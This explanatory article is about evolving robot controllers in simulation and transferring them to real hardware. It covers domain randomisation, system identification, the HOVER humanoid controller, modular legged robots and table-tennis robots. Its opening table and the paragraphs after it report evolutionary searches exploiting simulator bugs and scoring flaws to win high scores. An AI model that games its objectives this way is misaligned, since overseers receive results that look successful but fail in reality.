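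| Brake a landing aircraft gently | Brakes that applied an enormous force | The number was too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero |
| Get past walls in a video game | Robots that wiggled up and over the walls | A little-known bug in the game engine |
| Arrange carbon atoms with little energy | All the atoms at a single point | The energy model allowed atoms to overlap |

The soft robots evolved to exploit a shortcut meant to save computing time. The simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that these bodies were more stable. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the time steps long enough for the bottom cells to pass into the ground without being detected. The researchers fixed this by changing how the simulator chose its time steps, damping contact with the ground, and setting a minimum body size.

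Such repairs do not always solve the problem. After physicists corrected the carbon model, the next run broke another physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. Sims's repairs worked better, and his creatures went on to evolve realistic ways of moving.

The tall creatures that fell over instead of walking exploited a flaw in the scoring rather than the physics, since a real tower would also fall. Lehman and colleagues' collection shows that the flaws can be in any part of the program, including parts that work well for ordinary movements. They chose the stories from 90 submissions partly for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often evolution exploits a simulator.

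### Remedies and their cost in speed

The most common remedy, domain randomisation, sets simulated quantities such as friction, mass and motor delay to new random values at the start of each episode. A policy that depends on one exact value does badly in most episodes, so its average score is low. If the real values lie within the randomised range, a policy that scores well should also work in the physical world.

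Randomisation doesn't slow down individual steps, but each candidate needs more tests. If every member of a population has to face k versions of the world, the length of an evolutionary run becomes

T = G × (⌈kP/N⌉ × L/S + u)

If each candidate is tested in 30 versions of the world, 30,000 world copies can run all the tests for 1,000 candidates at once. More processors can make up for the extra work, so randomisation mainly uses the combined speed-up, which graphics processors provide plenty of. Randomisation can also reduce performance, since a robot that must cope with both ice and rubber may move more cautiously than one made for only one of them.

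Engineers can also fit the simulator to measurements, a process called system identification. They send the robot a series of commands, record its movements and then replay the same commands in simulation. Over n time steps, the replay error is

(1/n) × Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

where s_sim and s_real are the simulated and recorded states at each step. The engineers then adjust friction, mass and delays until the error is as small as possible. The recordings take place in real time, but afterwards the simulator runs as fast as before.

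If no setting fits, the model itself needs to improve, which slows the simulation. For example, halving the time step to reduce errors also halves S. Researchers can instead train a neural network to correct the simulator's predictions, but the network then has to run at every step.

Adding noise keeps a search from relying on details that the simulator gets wrong. Mouret and colleagues trace this idea to Jakobi, who in 1997 proposed hiding such details in an "envelope of noise". For instance, if the simulator models slipping feet badly, randomly varying the slippage prevents a gait from depending on it. Generating the noise takes little computing time, although noisy scores require more tests. Deciding where to add noise and how much takes people much longer, because Jakobi gave no general rule. Real sensor errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, so a policy that copes with simple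 random noise may still fail on a robot.

The remaining option is to score candidates on the robot, where S is 1 and N is the number of robots. A run of 200 generations with 40 candidates each, like those of Mouret and colleagues, would need 8,000 ten-second tests, or 22 hours of walking, plus the time to reset the robot. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) adds that hardware wears out and may break when the robot tries bad movements.

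Mouret and colleagues therefore tested only about ten gaits on the robot. Every 20 generations, they picked the candidate that differed most from the others and compared its real path with its simulated one. A program used these comparisons to predict which other gaits the simulator would get wrong. Evolution then favoured gaits with both a high simulated score and a good predicted match. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and on the robot. They went further on the robot than those from any other method in the comparison, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 tests, but fell short of the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres.

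*Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes a similar approach for robots made of living tissue. Researchers added noise to the controls and discarded the designs that failed. They then built some of the remaining designs and used the robots' measured behaviour to restrict later ones.

Physical tests also have a drawback, because evolution can adapt to one particular piece of hardware. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two electrical signals apart. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it depended on quirks of that chip. It got worse even when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit.

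### Walking robots

Domain randomisation has worked well for legged robots. One example is HOVER, a neural network that controls a humanoid's whole body, which was trained in two stages (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). First, a network with complete information about the simulated robot learned by reinforcement learning to imitate recorded human movements. A second network then learned to copy the first one's actions using only information that a real robot has.

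Nvidia's Jim Fan, who co-led the project, says HOVER has 1.5 million weights and gained a year of experience in about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. 80 Level's *Researchers Propose Neural Whole Body Controller for Humanoid Robots* quotes him as saying the simulator "accelerates physics by 10,000x faster than real time", and The Decoder repeats the figure. The paper gives neither the number of weights nor the training time.

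A year in 50 minutes is a combined speed-up of about 10,500. *HOVER WBC*, a guide to the training code, recommends at least 4,096 copies for good results. With 4,096 copies, each robot would have gained about two hours of experience at an S of about 2.6. The work also included converting the full set of human movements to fit the robot, which can take up to four days on 32 processor cores.

In the paper's tests, HOVER worked on a physical robot, a Unitree H1 about 1.8 metres tall. The researchers compared it with three specialised controllers on 20 standing movements, and it did better on 11 of 12 measures, though the differences were modest. Parts of the robot's body were on average about 48 millimetres from their target positions with HOVER, compared with 51 with the specialised controllers. The robot also walked and turned while the researchers switched between types of command, but they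 judged these tests only by eye.

Search has also produced new bodies that work outdoors. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built from identical modules, each with two rods, a motor and its own battery. Five modules can be combined into hundreds of billions of bodies. The researchers represented each body with a compressed "design genome" of eight numbers, and every simulated body learned to walk from scratch by reinforcement learning.

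Three of the bodies that the search found, with three, four and five modules, were built as physical robots. All had trained on a flat simulated surface, yet they walked over grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots without further training. During training, the simulator had randomised their masses, friction and joints, and had sometimes repeated the previous command to imitate delays in the wireless link. However, the three-module robot sometimes flipped over on slippery leaf litter, and a single module could roll over uneven bricks but not grass.

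Yu and colleagues searched for designs with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose the next design, although they speak of evolution. Lehman and colleagues describe a clearer case of evolution, a six-legged robot by Cully and colleagues. Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites, the method that keeps the best candidate of each type, to evolve a large collection of gaits in simulation. The gaits differed in how much of the time each foot touched the ground. When the real robot had a broken leg or motor, it tried gaits from this collection and took less than two minutes to find one that worked. The slow search took place in simulation before the damage, and only a few trials had to run in real time.

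Even robots that walk successfully in the physical world are often slower than they were in simulation. In *Gait Generation Balancing Joint Load and Mobility for Legged Modular Robots* (2026), a four-legged robot walked at 0.081 metres per second in simulation and 0.068 in reality. A six-legged robot slowed from 0.094 to 0.068, losing the speed advantage it had in simulation. It also slipped on a slope that the four-legged robot climbed, and it could not get over a step without support because its body sagged.

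### Table tennis

In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues trained the controllers of a Google DeepMind table tennis robot in simulation, using a form of evolution strategies. Each of the robot's 17 skills, such as a forehand or the return of a serve, used a network with about 10,000 weights, and another controller chose which skill to use. The basic skills took about 2.4 billion simulated steps each, on 6,000 parallel workers.

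The robot played 29 people it had never faced and won 13 matches. It beat all the beginners and 55 per cent of the intermediate players, but lost every match against the most advanced ones.

The researchers chose evolution strategies because the reinforcement learning methods PPO and SAC produced jerkier movements. They suspect that the evolved controllers transferred well because they moved more smoothly and perhaps because they adapted less to the simulator's quirks. In simulation the robot typically returned 80 per cent or more of the balls, but in reality it returned fewer and often hit them just past the end of the table. The paddle's rubber also behaved so differently with topspin and underspin that the simulator needed separate settings for each.

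The simulator could calculate a ball's flight, but the researchers needed real play to find out which balls people would hit. They started with about 2,600 combinations of starting position, speed and spin, taken from 40 minutes of people playing each other and from some balls launched by a machine. They trained the robot on these, let people play against it, added the new balls and trained it again. They ran seven such cycles for rallies and two for serves over three months, with more than 50 opponents, and the robot was still improving when they stopped. A faster simulator would have shortened the training in each cycle but not the time spent playing against people.

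Robots have since become much better at table tennis. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* presents Ace, a robot that uses reinforcement learning rather than evolution. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players but lost both of its matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace beat seven ranked professionals under official rules, including Miyuu Kihara, whom the company lists as 26th in the world.

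### Simulation as an examination

A simulator that is too inaccurate for training may still be useful for comparing robot-control models. Genesis AI tested this in 2026 with three of its own models, which had learned only from real-world data. It ran 14 tasks both in its Genesis World simulator and on physical robots, with 200 attempts per task. Simulated and physical results had a correlation of 0.90 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.74 to 0.93), where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The models' ranking in simulation mostly matched their ranking in the physical tests.

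This is encouraging for such a fast test, but Genesis AI tested its own product on tasks it chose. A high correlation also doesn't mean success rates match. If every model succeeded exactly half as often in simulation as in reality, the correlation would still be 1.

The result is weaker evidence about evolution inside the simulator, because the company kept simulated data out of training so that a model could not score well by adapting to the simulator. An evolutionary search would choose among thousands of candidates by their simulated scores, so any that exploit an error in the simulator could win. The correlation could then be much lower among the winners than among the three models in the test.

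### Which skills transfer

Walking, balancing and flying small drones transfer well from simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues cite drones trained in simulation that beat human champions in races. Engineers know the main laws of motion for these machines and which quantities are uncertain, so they can randomise those quantities over a sensible range. The robot can also correct small errors. If a foot slips slightly further than in simulation, the robot senses the tilt and adjusts its next movement. This requires a policy that recovers from many disturbances, and simulators can generate millions of disturbances for training.

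Skills for handling objects transfer less reliably to the physical world. Robots have learned in simulation to rearrange objects on tables and to assemble parts, but a grasp depends on small details of friction and shape, and a robot may be unable to reach an object it has dropped. Cloth, food and other soft materials introduce further errors and, as the benchmarks showed, take far longer to simulate.

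Skills that depend on people pose a different problem because there are no equations for human behaviour. Simulated humans are usually simple agents with fixed patterns of movement, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, and a policy may learn to exploit those patterns. Table tennis is an unusually easy case because the opponent affects the robot only through the ball's position, speed and spin, so researchers can record thousands of shots without modelling the person who hit them. Teachers, nurses and negotiators deal with people who remember, misunderstand and change their minds, and a few numbers can't describe what those people will do next. Language models could play these people in a simulation, but agents would then adapt to how the models behave, and tests with real people would have to run in real time.

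Effects that nobody thought to program are a harder limit, because randomisation can only vary what the simulation already includes, such as the friction of a floor. Because Thompson's circuit evolved on a real chip, it used physical effects that an ordinary simulation would not have contained. Likewise, a population that evolved among rigid blocks would learn nothing about wet clay, even after a million simulated years.
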